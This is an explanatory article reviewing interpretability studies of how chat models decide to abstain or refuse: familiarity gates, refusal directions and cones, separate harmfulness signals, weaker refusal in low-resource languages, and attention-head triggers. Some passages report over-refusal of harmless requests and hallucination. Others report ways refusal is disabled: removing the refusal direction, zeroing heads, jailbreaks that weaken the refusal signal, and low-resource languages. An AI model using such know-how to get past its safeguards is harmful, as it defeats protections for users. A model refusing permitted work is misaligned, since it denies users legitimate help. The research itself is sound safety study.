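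If "unknown name" features help cause abstention, activating them for Jordan should make the model abstain, but it didn't. Perhaps the "known" features were still strong enough to prevent abstention, or perhaps the connection matters less than the graph suggests.

The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity on the same prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

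### The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

The researchers next asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. The model abstained, and the "known answer" features were inactive. Activating them artificially made the model invent an answer.

When Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't co-author. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly, and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned these "known" features down far enough, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model declined to answer.

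The gate opened because the name was familiar, although the model could not reliably supply the fact. Familiarity is a good guide for Jordan, since text that mentions him often mentions basketball too. Recognising Karpathy as an AI researcher is much weaker evidence that the model can recall the title of one of his papers. A gate that relies on familiarity will fail in cases like this, and the errors will tend to be believable. The model's associations with Karpathy were enough to produce a well-known paper on the right subject, which is harder for a user to spot as an error than the pickleball answer.

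Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows. The circuit may only estimate what the model is likely to know, based on who or what the question is about. They also traced only this one natural hallucination in detail, so their work doesn't show how many other hallucinations have the same cause.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

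One reason is that a graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, and the imitation may produce a similar output through different computations. The transcoder also doesn't reproduce the model exactly. The graph represents the difference as "error nodes", which can affect the output but have no interpretation.

Inhibition is hard to see in a graph because graphs normally include only active features, and the "can't answer" features are mostly inactive on the Jordan question. The researchers found them by comparing the Jordan question with the Batkin one, then looking for what had inhibited them. Without such a comparison, a suppressed feature is hard to find among tens of millions of others that are inactive for unrelated reasons.

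The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. If a familiar name changes which earlier words a head attends to, the graph shows the result but not the cause. Lindsey and colleagues warn that using these methods and finding no problems in a model would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Familiar and unfamiliar entities in Gemma

Independent evidence for part of the circuit comes from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, to compare the names of known and unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

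Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One "unknown" feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown entities across categories were in the middle layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

Ferrando and colleagues used activation steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it abstain on questions about LeBron James. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, but in one example the model generated the claim that Wilson Brown was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. When they edited the weights so that no component could write along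 the "unknown" direction, abstention fell sharply.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training. The model had therefore already learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar entities, and fine-tuning apparently linked this distinction to declining to answer.

The "unknown" feature also affected how the model retrieves facts. In prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", certain attention heads collect facts from the position of the film's name. Strengthening the feature reduced these heads' attention to the name. In Gemma, unfamiliarity can therefore both trigger an apology and interfere with finding an answer. An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns would miss this kind of interference.

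Gemma's response to the "unknown" feature was much clearer than Haiku's response to the "unknown name" features, but the steering was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama.

This evidence also has a gap because Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities that fell between "known" and "unknown". This made the comparison cleaner but removed many of the partly known cases in which a familiarity-based gate is most likely to fail.

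A different feature, found in an earlier Gemma 2B chat model, was a better clue to such failures. This feature is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, and it tended to be stronger before wrong answers than before correct ones. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, it was stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time. The model had answered in all of these cases, so its activations carried some information about likely errors without causing it to abstain.

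According to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a familiarity gate abstains more often on rarely mentioned entities, so users interested in them get fewer answers. The same study found that steering could suppress abstention as easily as cause it.

### Models that answer by default

Some chat models do not abstain by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three small models on 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended.

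Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B abstained 147 times, always on questions about recent events. It never abstained on the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about recent events mentioned a year, so the gate in Qwen may respond more to recent dates than to unfamiliar facts. Kazei also found no feature that marked wrong answers in general. Qwen appears to answer by default, whereas Haiku declines by default.

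Kazei then changed the residual stream once, just before the first word of the reply, along a direction that distinguished abstentions from wrong answers. Each row below covers 30 questions.

| Qwen's original reply | Direction of the push | Replies that opened like an abstention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Towards abstaining | 97% | 30% abstained |
| Abstention | Towards answering | 0% | 77% gave a wrong answer |
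| Correct answer | Towards abstaining | 63% | 57% were still correct |
| Correct answer | Towards answering | 0% | 93% were still correct |

The direction controlled the opening words of a reply far better than the rest. A reply could begin "As of 2024" and still give a false answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, produced abstention at about the same rate, one in three. Pushing the model towards answering mostly produced errors, so the model lacked usable knowledge when it abstained.

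Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku and abstained on 97.5% of the recent questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its activations also contained more information about whether an answer would be right. On a separate set of factual questions, a probe predicted correctness 24.9 percentage points better than the best classifier that saw only the question, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage (20.8 points) remained after Kazei removed the abstentions, so the probe wasn't only detecting upcoming abstentions.

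A gate that used this information might avoid some of the errors that familiarity causes, but a probe can't show whether Llama already uses it. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from Llama's fine-tuning, which included examples of abstaining on questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly. The models differ in other ways too, though. The study covers only small models and used Qwen3-1.7B to grade the replies, and Kazei did not systematically check the reference answers before the experiments.

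Work on larger models also found a tendency to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each reply began, they subtracted the highest logit among words that begin an abstention from the highest among all other words:

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in \text{answer}} z_t \;-\; \max_{t \in \text{abstain}} z_t$$

A positive value means the model will probably answer, and the sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. On questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text, the value was positive 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

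Nguyen and colleagues report that support for answering builds up in earlier layers and that later signals for abstention often fail to overcome it. The order is nearly the opposite in Haiku, where support for abstention comes first and familiarity has to remove it. The two results don't directly conflict, since most of the unanswerable questions in the Nguyen study lacked necessary information rather than involving unfamiliar names. Nguyen and colleagues classified components by how differently each one contributed on answerable and unanswerable questions, so an "abstention" component may not always push towards abstention.

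### A default "No" about injected thoughts

Research on introspection, here meaning a model's ability to report changes to its own activations, may provide a second case of a default denial. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With their main settings, it reported detecting one in just under 40% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one.

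Macar and colleagues traced the "No" to a set of features in later layers, which they call gates. The gates are most active when no vector is injected. An injected vector activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which inhibit the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

One test kept the injection but reset the leading gate features to their no-injection levels, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Another copied the lowered gate activity into runs without an injection, and the model then claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore affect the model's answer but don't fully determine it.

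Gemma's mechanism closely resembles Haiku's in outline. Both models have features that support a negative reply by default, and evidence for a positive reply inhibits them. Fine-tuning also seems to matter in both. The default "No" helps make a later "Yes" informative. Before fine-tuning, when the main gate's pattern was much weaker, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one.

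A small group of "known" features opens Haiku's gate, and the researchers could identify and manipulate them. Gemma instead has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing a few of the strongest hardly affects detection. Haiku's typical error was that familiarity opened the gate when it should have stayed closed, while Gemma's gate often stays closed when there is something to report.

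Opening Gemma's gate doesn't ensure that the model names the right concept either. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests and used a weaker injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. But the model both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 24.1% of trials, so most detections came without a correct name. As in the Karpathy example, largely separate mechanisms determined whether the model answered and what it said. The gate features kept their usual pattern after the refusal direction was removed, which suggests that the default "No" is not just a form of refusal.

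*Latent Introspection* (2026) makes the parallel less certain. It describes signs of detection that appear in a model's middle layers and then drop sharply near the output. Fine-tuning might cause the drop, but so might patterns in the original training text or the strangeness of the question, and the study didn't test these explanations.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation. They studied attention heads instead, in smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each model had to identify which of ten positions contained an injected vector, or answer "none". One group of heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two later heads helped select which one. Resetting the first group to its state without an injection suppressed reports even when the later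 heads still carried information about the position.

This supports the idea of a gate on introspective reports, but it doesn't show that the gate works by inhibiting a default denial. In runs without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 70% of the time when the digit labels were in order, but only 13% of the time in a version of the task that shuffled them. The model therefore doesn't have a dependable default "No" for a gate to inhibit.

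## The refusal direction in chat models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" response is on by default, and familiarity with the subject of a question switches it off. By contrast, chat models normally refuse harmful requests only when something about the request triggers a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in the residual stream could act as the trigger. They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

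To find the direction, they gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. After a user's message, a chat model receives a few fixed markers that signal the start of its own turn. The researchers recorded the residual stream at these markers, averaged it over each set of instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The subtraction mostly cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English. It gives one candidate vector for each layer and marker. Arditi and colleagues used a separate set of prompts to choose the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on other behaviour.

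To test whether the vector influences behaviour, the researchers added it to the residual stream while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions:

$$x' = x + r$$

Adding the refusal direction to chat models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests.

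Arditi and colleagues therefore describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is reasonable if those words are used loosely. They named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, but note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The yoga reply is ambiguous in the same way. The vector may have caused the model to represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then generated a reason for.

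### Concept cones

A single direction can be enough to control refusal even if other directions also control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They adjusted random vectors by gradient descent, instead of averaging activations, until the vectors controlled refusal with little effect on ordinary answers.

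They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions is built from $N$ perpendicular directions and contains every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional one is like the corner of a room. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the edges of a refusal cone, then $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$ should control refusal too. The definition excludes negative coefficients because they would work against refusal.

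All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, but the quality of the cones fell as the number of dimensions grew. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone, and the weakest had much less control over refusal in the larger cones. Quality fell faster in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, possibly because they have less room for separate directions. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

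At a single layer, adding one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change the amount of the other, but later layers can mix them. When the researchers removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test of independence than perpendicularity, in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this standard and still controlled refusal, although the effect tended to shrink with each new direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of several such directions added up, as one would expect if they belonged to separate mechanisms.

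The search by Wollschläger and colleagues may have missed more distinct mechanisms. They generated its target refusals and answers by intervening on the original averaged direction, so every new direction was trained to reproduce the same behaviour. A cone also describes directions that a model responds to, some of which may never matter in normal use. The researchers did show that changing a prompt can weaken one of the independent directions, so input text can at least affect it.

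### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that aren't harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate averaged direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

| Reason for declining | Kinds of prompt |
|---|---|
| Safety or policy | Two general sets of unsafe requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice |
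| Limits of the model | Requests it has no means to carry out, requests that treat it as human |
| Missing information | Incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer |
| No good reason (over-refusal) | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |

They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

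Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma, directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for the same kind of refusal, calculated from different prompts, typically had a similarity of 0.95 or more, so the differences between kinds are much too large to be sampling noise. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals based on missing information or the model's limits.

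A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two directions doesn't show on its own that they share a mechanism for refusal. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so 0.5 suggests that the two have something in common, but that could be the baseline they were measured from. For ten of the 11 kinds of prompt, Joad and colleagues subtracted averages taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two unrelated kinds of prompt and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart, which is a similarity of 0.5.

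Steering gives better evidence. The steering test used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each group. The table gives results for some of the directions in Gemma. The last column comes from a separate test with 25 harmful prompts per direction, in which a language model classified the reason given in each refusal.

| Direction added | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Most common reason given |
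|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Treating the model as human | 100% | 97% | Limits of the model (100%) |
| Question with no determinate answer | 96% | 93% | Limits of the model (92%) |
| Incomplete request | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Over-refusal | 98% | 100% | Safety or ethics (60%) |

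Each direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so none of them helped the model distinguish the two. The directions differed in the explanation the model gave for refusing. For example, researchers asked a steered model how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it replied that an AI is not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced refusals based on safety.

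The rates in the table are so close to 100% that most differences between directions would not show. Joad and colleagues report broadly the same trade-off with weaker steering, although some directions unrelated to safety approached full refusal a little more slowly. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both rates at about 50%.

A better choice of direction can improve the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. On a test of exaggerated caution, Wollschläger and colleagues found that their optimised directions made models refuse more harmful requests than the averaged direction did, for the same number of harmless requests refused. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' finding, because they compared averaged directions with one another. Choosing a different category of prompt to average doesn't seem to improve the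 trade-off.

### Which claims about a single direction survive

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind the similar effects. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a larger number specific to one or a few kinds, such as features related to legal disclaimers. Steering with ten refusal features at a time raised both kinds of refusal by the same amount, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

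A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each refusal direction is about 0.7 parts a common direction $c$ and 0.7 parts something of its own, with all these parts perpendicular:

$$r_1 = 0.7\,c + 0.7\,s_1, \qquad r_2 = 0.7\,c + 0.7\,s_2$$

The cosine similarity of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is then about 0.5, but steering with either one adds the same amount of $c$. If $c$ determines whether the model refuses and $s_1$ and $s_2$ affect its choice of words, the two directions will produce the same number of refusals, but in different styles. The real features, which language models labelled, are messier, and some of the shared ones seemed to be about harm in one set of prompts and about the model's abilities in another.

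The three studies describe different things, and most of their results don't conflict. Arditi and colleagues found one direction that is enough to control refusal of harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for every direction that controls refusal in this way, and found many. Joad and colleagues measured how the model's activations differ between kinds of request, then showed that steering along any of those differences has much the same effect.

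The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that refusal as a whole depends on a single direction. Joad and colleagues found that models without the safety direction still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. The cones are evidence against a single direction even for harmful requests.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the ambiguity in the original experiment by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", which is a question about a trading strategy.

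They recorded the residual stream at two places, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the markers that follow it. At each place, they calculated the average for harmful requests that the model refused and the average for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the exceptional cases resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

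Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused usually had negative scores at the end of the instruction, meaning they resembled other harmless requests. At the final marker, their scores were usually positive because they resembled other refused requests. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the reverse pattern. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B seemed to represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal mainly at the final marker, although in Llama 2 the refusal signal appeared only in later layers.

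Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, but either could cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, so a signal of harm doesn't always lead to refusal.

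To separate the two effects, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction began to change models' replies from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

This is good evidence that the directions do different things. The harmfulness direction leads to refusals in ordinary conversation but to "Certainly" here, so it can't simply make negative replies more likely. The refusal direction makes a negative reply more likely in both settings, whatever that reply means. However, the comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question and the refusal direction to the whole prompt. The refusal direction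 had little effect otherwise. They also had to word the question differently for different models.

Harmfulness directions seem to be more specific to the kind of harm than refusal directions are. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Joad and colleagues typically found much lower similarities between refusal directions, of 0.4 to 0.6. This is probably because all of Zhao's categories involve harm, while Joad's also include unclear and impossible requests, but the studies also used different models and prompts.

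### Where the separation leads to errors

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps explain over-refusal. Llama 2's activations suggest that it represented the wrongly refused requests as harmless but refused them anyway. Words such as "kill" or "strangle" may trigger the refusal signal without a matching harmfulness signal. The opposite error also occurs. Zhao and colleagues found that some successful jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place.

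A safeguard could use the harmfulness signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built a simple detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request as harmful if its harmfulness score, averaged across layers, is positive. The score hardly changed after fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests, so the signal may remain even when changes to the weights stop a model from refusing. Depending on the model, the detector also correctly classified between 79% and 100% of the harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

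The detector caught 94% of harmful requests that had received an answer in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions detected about a third of unsafe messages, fewer than the 47% detected by Llama Guard 3, a model trained for the purpose. Part of the difficulty is that harmfulness varies by category, so a detector built from a few kinds of harm can miss others. Adding 50 examples of each new kind greatly improved the results on another test set.

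### Harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graphs for Haiku support the same division. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Neither word alone triggers a refusal, so the model has to detect that the combination is dangerous.

Lindsey and colleagues found two connected groups of features in this part of the model. Features in the first group respond to particular dangers, mostly in ordinary text that mentions them. They activate a second group, "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request in conversation and then activate refusal features. Using a different method, Zhao and colleagues also found that models represent harms more specifically than refusal.

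The researchers also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and identified several dozen features that regularly influenced refusals. These fell loosely into several groups, which suggested a more complicated mechanism than a single yes-or-no classifier. When they trained transcoders only on ordinary text, without conversations, they found very few refusal features. They hypothesize that the model learns about different harms from ordinary text, and fine-tuning then connects that knowledge to general features for harmful requests. This evidence is only suggestive, because it depends on which features the transcoders happened to find.

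If specific harm features have to activate the general ones, refusal can fail before the gate receives any signal. This happened in one jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Haiku had active features for a dangerous subject and for a request for instructions, but it did not combine them until it had begun to answer. When the researchers activated the combined feature earlier, the "harmful request" features also became active, and the model could refuse immediately.

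### When the harm signal is too weak

A similar failure may explain why models refuse less reliably in some languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B with matched harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages. The models refused most harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data but complied much more often in languages with little.

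Ifebi and colleagues describe refusal as a threshold. The model refuses when the activation $h$ extends far enough along the refusal direction $\hat r$, which has a length of 1:

$$\hat r \cdot h > \tau$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold $\tau$ is 4 and a harmful request adds a vector of length 10. If that vector is at 60 degrees to the refusal direction, its component along that direction is $10 \cos 60° = 5$, which is above the threshold, so the model refuses. At 75 degrees the component is only 2.6, so the model answers. The vector is the same length in both cases, so a probe could still detect the harm.

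The researchers found a similar pattern in languages with moderately little training data. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well, scoring at least 0.85 where guessing scores 0.5, but the activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction. In the languages with the least data, the harm signal itself deteriorated, and for some of them the probes did little better than guessing in the later layers. The part of the residual stream that represented harm in these languages was also almost perpendicular to the part that represented it in English.

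The refusal direction itself seemed intact. Ifebi and colleagues found no case where a strong enough harm signal reached it and something then blocked the refusal. They also fitted five-dimensional cones and found that only the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts across most languages. The others were close to useless or worse outside English. Refusal may therefore have several dimensions in English but depend mainly on one of them in other languages.

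This explanation rests on probes and measurements of geometry. The researchers did not strengthen the harm signal in a low-resource language to see whether refusals returned, which would be a more direct test. They also relied on machine translation, so some of the weak signals could come from mistranslated prompts. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a stronger refusal signal in Qwen but a weaker one in Llama and Aya, which a simple threshold account doesn't predict.

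If this account is broadly right, making the gate more sensitive would be a poor fix. A lower threshold might work where the harm signal is clear but points in the wrong direction. In the languages with the least data, however, the model doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well enough, so a lower threshold would make it refuse more of both. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models must first get better at recognising harm in those languages.

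## Attention heads that trigger refusal in Qwen, Phi and Gemma

Chat models appear to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so something has to connect the two. Frank (2026), in the single-author preprint *How Alignment Routes*, looked for this connection among the attention heads of three fairly small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. In each model, one head partway through the network seems to act as a trigger. It responds to content that earlier layers have detected, and its output leads later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, to strengthen the refusal signal.

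It follows Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which argued that the usual evaluations check whether a model encodes dangerous concepts and whether it refuses harmful requests, but not how the model gets from one to the other.

The newer experiments compare pairs of prompts. Qwen received 120 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, each paired with a control question of the same form. For "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?", the control is about the Berlin Wall. Another 120 pairs match harmful requests with harmless ones.

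Qwen answered most of the political questions. An automated count found nine refusals, eight of them about Tiananmen, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. On other topics the model often gave a factual, evasive or slanted reply. The evidence from Qwen is therefore mostly about an internal tendency to refuse, which may not lead to an actual refusal.

### Why the direct effect misses the trigger

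An obvious way to find the heads responsible for refusal is to measure how much each one adds to the logits of refusal words. For each pair, Frank defined a direction that points from the first meaningful word of the model's normal answer to the control question towards a set of refusal words:

$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r \;-\; u_a$$

Here $R$ is the set of refusal tokens, $a$ is the answer token, and $u$ is the vector that the network's final matrix uses to compute a token's logit. A head's direct effect is the component of its output along $d$, after the final rescaling of the residual stream. Frank subtracted the effect on the control question from the effect on the sensitive one, then ranked all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B by the size of the average difference.

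Later tests identified head L17H17 as the trigger, but it ranked 292nd in the larger sample and contributed less than 1% of the total. It ranked between 277th and 314th under four slightly different definitions of $d$, so its low rank isn't due to the words Frank chose.

The ranking misses the trigger because it counts only what each head adds directly to the output. Suppose a head adds 0.05 to the margin between refusing and answering. It also writes a vector that has no direct effect on any refusal word but activates six later heads, each of which adds 0.5. Removing the first head would lower the margin by 3.05, but the ranking would count only its direct 0.05 and place it below all six later heads.

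### Finding the trigger by patching

Frank next altered each head's activation along a single direction to see whether this made a normal answer more likely. For the ten heads with the strongest effects in Qwen, Frank then used activation patching between the two prompts of each pair.

Let $\ell$ be the average negative log-probability, per token, of the first few words of the control answer. It is high when the model finds those words unlikely. For a sensitive question $s$, a control question $c$ and a head $h$, the two patching scores are

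$$\text{necessity} = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)$$

where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head's activation comes from the control run. Necessity is positive if giving the head its Berlin Wall activation makes the normal answer more likely after the Tiananmen question. Sufficiency is positive if giving it the Tiananmen activation makes that answer less likely after the Berlin Wall question. Frank treats a head with both as a possible trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier.

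L17H17 had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency among the ten heads. Frank multiplied its average necessity by its average sufficiency, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly flipped signs. The real product was about 70 times the average random one, and no random product was as large.

The effect is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it's small: the head's necessity was 1.1% of the total gap, $\ell(s) - \ell(c)$. Part of that gap is unrelated to refusal, because an answer about the Berlin Wall fits a question about Tiananmen badly anyway. The head's share of the refusal signal could therefore be larger. Frank also patched only ten of the 1,152 heads, so a stronger trigger could be among the rest.

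### Removing the trigger

If L17H17 activates later heads, those heads should contribute less to refusal without it. Frank tested this by zeroing L17H17's output and remeasuring the direct effects of selected later heads.

| Model | Attention heads | Layer of the trigger | Trigger's necessity | Later heads that contributed less without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
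| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 13 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 13 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

The sufficiency values were also small. But the order is the same in all three models, and in each one a head near the middle affects most of the later heads Frank tested. This is better evidence of a chain than a list of heads active during refusals, because it shows that some heads depend on an earlier one.

In every model, however, one of the later heads contributed more to refusal after the trigger was removed. In Phi, this was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier. The increase could be a form of self-repair, but Frank didn't test that explanation.

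Some of the weakening may also not be specific to the trigger. In a check on 20 pairs, removing L17H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, while removing random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9%. The most disruptive random head reduced them by 7.7%, so L17H17 had a larger effect, but not by a huge margin.

In Qwen, the changes in the six later heads together reduce refusal's margin over the normal answer by only about 0.04 logits. By itself, that would lower the odds of a refusal word relative to the answer word by about 4%.

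### What happens to the text

Frank tested whether intervening on different groups of heads changes what Phi-4-mini writes, using 120 prompts from the set of harmful requests. People then judged whether each reply in a sample was a refusal, without knowing which intervention had produced it.

| Heads affected | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The trigger alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the trigger's layer | 30 of 33 |
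| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Without the trigger, Phi refused almost as often as before. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8. But the ten-head result is far outside what chance would produce. On the 15 prompts in both samples, 11 replies changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way.

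The ratings seem reliable, as the two main raters agreed on 194 of 198 replies. The sampling was less rigorous, because Frank had planned to score all 720 replies but chose a smaller set after the first rater had scored some of them. Frank didn't use the ratings or the text of the replies to select the set, but had already seen some overall counts.

A threshold could explain why one head changes so little and ten change so much. If refusal leads the normal answer by 3 logits, the model still refuses when that lead shrinks by 0.5, but it answers when the lead shrinks by 4. Patching could detect the 0.5-logit drop even though the reply stayed the same.

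In Gemma, Frank made a much larger intervention, altering all the groups of heads identified by the internal tests, but refusals only fell from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. An automated method scored these replies, but it would have to have mistaken many answers for refusals to hide a result like Phi's. Gemma's trigger also had the highest necessity score of the three, so a higher internal score doesn't mean more control over behaviour.

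Internal measurements were also poor predictors of individual replies in Phi. Across all the interventions, a bigger drop in a signal associated with harmful prompts was correlated with fewer refusals (0.43), mostly because some interventions had larger effects than others on both the signal and the replies. Within any one intervention, the correlation was close to zero (−0.09), but this figure is uncertain because nearly every reply had the same outcome in three of the five interventions.

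### Is it "the gate"?

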